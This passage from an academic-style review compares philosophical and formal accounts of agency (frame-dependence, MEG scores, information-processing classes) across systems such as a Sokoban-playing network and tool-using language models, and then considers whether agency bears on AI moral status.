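Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, adapt these conditions into four: having a boundary, being the source of one's actions, having a goal, and adapting to pursue it. They argue that to apply each condition, an observer must make a choice that the system itself does not determine. They call the four choices together a reference frame.

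A broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees fits the goal of doing so, so the observer needs a principle for deciding which goals are meaningful. A fixed policy adapts if any change in its output counts as adaptation, but not if only a change in the policy counts. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that whether a system is the source of its actions depends on which variables the observer includes in the causal model.

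The choice of boundary can change a score. Abel and colleagues mention a network whose boundary could include all its layers and its random-number generator, or only the last few layers. Suppose the mouse that goes to the cheese with probability 0.8 does so by drawing a random number between 0 and 1 and going when the number is below 0.8. If the generator is inside the boundary, the mouse behaves randomly, and no goal concerning the mouse and the cheese gives it a MEG score above 0.19 nats.

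If the generator is outside the mouse, the mouse observes the random number just as it observes the location of the cheese. Its movements haven't changed, but they are now deterministic given what it observes. An odd goal, getting the cheese when the number is below 0.8 and missing it otherwise, predicts every move and scores 0.69 nats. By McGregor and colleagues' theorem, the mouse is also now uniquely optimal for some goal, which it was not before.

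A narrower boundary can even exclude the planning from the system. If an observer counts only the final layers of the Sokoban network as the system, those layers receive the route as an input and only follow it.

Abel and colleagues acknowledge that their argument is purely philosophical and that they have no precise definition of a frame. They also call the choices arbitrary, which may go too far. Barandiaran and colleagues required a system to draw its own boundary so that an observer would not have to choose one. A cell's membrane is a good reason to prefer one boundary to another. A trained network has nothing comparable, so Abel and colleagues' argument is more convincing for learned policies than for cells.

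### When the rule itself changes

Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2025), in *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, object that frame-dependence makes agency a property of a perspective and not of a system. They propose a condition on how the system processes information, which they consider necessary but not sufficient for agency. A Class I system reacts only to its current input. A Class II system has internal states that carry traces of past inputs, but its rule for using them stays the same. In a Class III system, the rule changes as a result of the system's own activity:

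R_t = T_t[I_t] + ε_t

T_(t+1) = G(T_t, R_t)

Here I_t is the input at time t, R_t is the response, ε_t is random error and T_t is the current rule. G determines how the response changes the rule. Only Class III systems can be agents.

Kagan and colleagues argue that behaviour alone is not enough evidence of agency, partly because circumstances can hide a capacity, as when the best poker player loses through bad luck. Yet they use records of inputs and outputs to demonstrate their own classes. They simulated a memristor, an electrical component whose resistance depends on the current that has previously passed through it, and a version that also adjusts its own sensitivity. They fed both a signal whose frequency rose from 0.1 to 10 cycles per second. The ordinary component's sensitivity settled at a constant level while the adaptive one's rose markedly, so behaviour can provide evidence of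 adaptation.

A system's behaviour cannot show that it belongs to Class III, because a fixed rule with more internal states could produce the same responses. If an observer treats T_t as another internal state, updated by the fixed rule G, the system fits the description of Class II. Inspecting the mechanism does not settle which class the system belongs to either, because both descriptions are true of it. The condition therefore also seems to depend on a frame.

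The examples are also hard to sort. Kagan and colleagues place on/off thermostats in Class I but "bang-bang" thermostats, which also switch fully on or off, in Class II. They place recurrent neural networks in Class III, which would include the Sokoban network, although its weights are frozen during play and only its memory changes. A language model's class depends on whether its growing context counts as changing its rule or only its input.

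### Four systems compared

The table applies these accounts to a device that follows walls, a program that plays from an endgame tablebase, the Sokoban network and a tool-using language model. An asterisk marks a classification that the original account does not give for that kind of system.

| Account | Wall-follower | Tablebase program | Sokoban network | Tool-using language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
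| Prediction-based test | Device | Agent* | Probably agent* | Often agent* |
| Butlin | Not an agent* | Not an agent* | Agent | Depends on its training* |
| Dung | Little or no agency* | Compares outcomes, but learned nothing* | Learned to plan, but only in a virtual world* | Can affect the real world, but waits for a prompt* |
| Wong | Neither kind of evidence* | Behavioural evidence only* | Both kinds of evidence* | Behavioural evidence, unclear architecture* |
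| Barandiaran and colleagues | Not an agent* | Not an agent* | Not an agent* | Not an agent* |
| Kagan and colleagues | Below Class III* | Below Class III* | Class III | Unclear* |

The accounts roughly agree only about the wall-follower. The tablebase program does well on prediction but fails every learning requirement. The Sokoban network clearly fails only the self-maintenance requirement.

### From agency to moral status

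Agency might also affect how people ought to treat a system. In *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (2024), Long, Sebo and colleagues argue that there is a realistic possibility that some AI systems will soon matter morally for their own sake. On their account, a system might matter because it is conscious, meaning that it has experiences, or because it has robust agency, which involves more than steering towards an outcome. For example, a robust agent might act on its own beliefs, desires and intentions, and be able to reflect on them. One reason to think robust agency could matter morally is that a being with desires can have them frustrated, and so might have interests even if it feels nothing.

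Kagan and colleagues side with the view that moral status requires consciousness, so only conscious agency could confer it. They therefore see a Class III system as having at most a precursor of what matters for moral status. This makes the evidence much harder to get, because scores for how well a goal predicts behaviour don't measure experience.

Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency*, deny that current AI systems have genuine agency. One of their reasons is that these systems operate within the rigid limits of pre-programmed objectives. The CoinRun network weakens this reason, because it learned something its designers had not intended. But it gives little support to the opposite conclusion, since it would be strange to think that the network acquired interests by learning the wrong habit.

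A positive result on a gridworld test is far too weak for either route. In *Agents and Devices*, the triangle's path to the magenta balloon favoured "agent" by odds of more than 900 to 1, although the triangle had no policy or desires of its own. The test did not check for beliefs the system could revise, reasons it could reflect on, or experience.

The Sokoban network is a better candidate because it forms plans that guide its moves. But researchers have not shown that it can question whether to push boxes onto targets, and its plans are not evidence that it feels anything when it fails.

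A negative result would also be weak evidence. Dung points out that people with locked-in syndrome, who can move only their eyes, lack efficacy but score highly on every other dimension of agency. If a test looked only at how they moved through a room, there would be almost nothing to predict.
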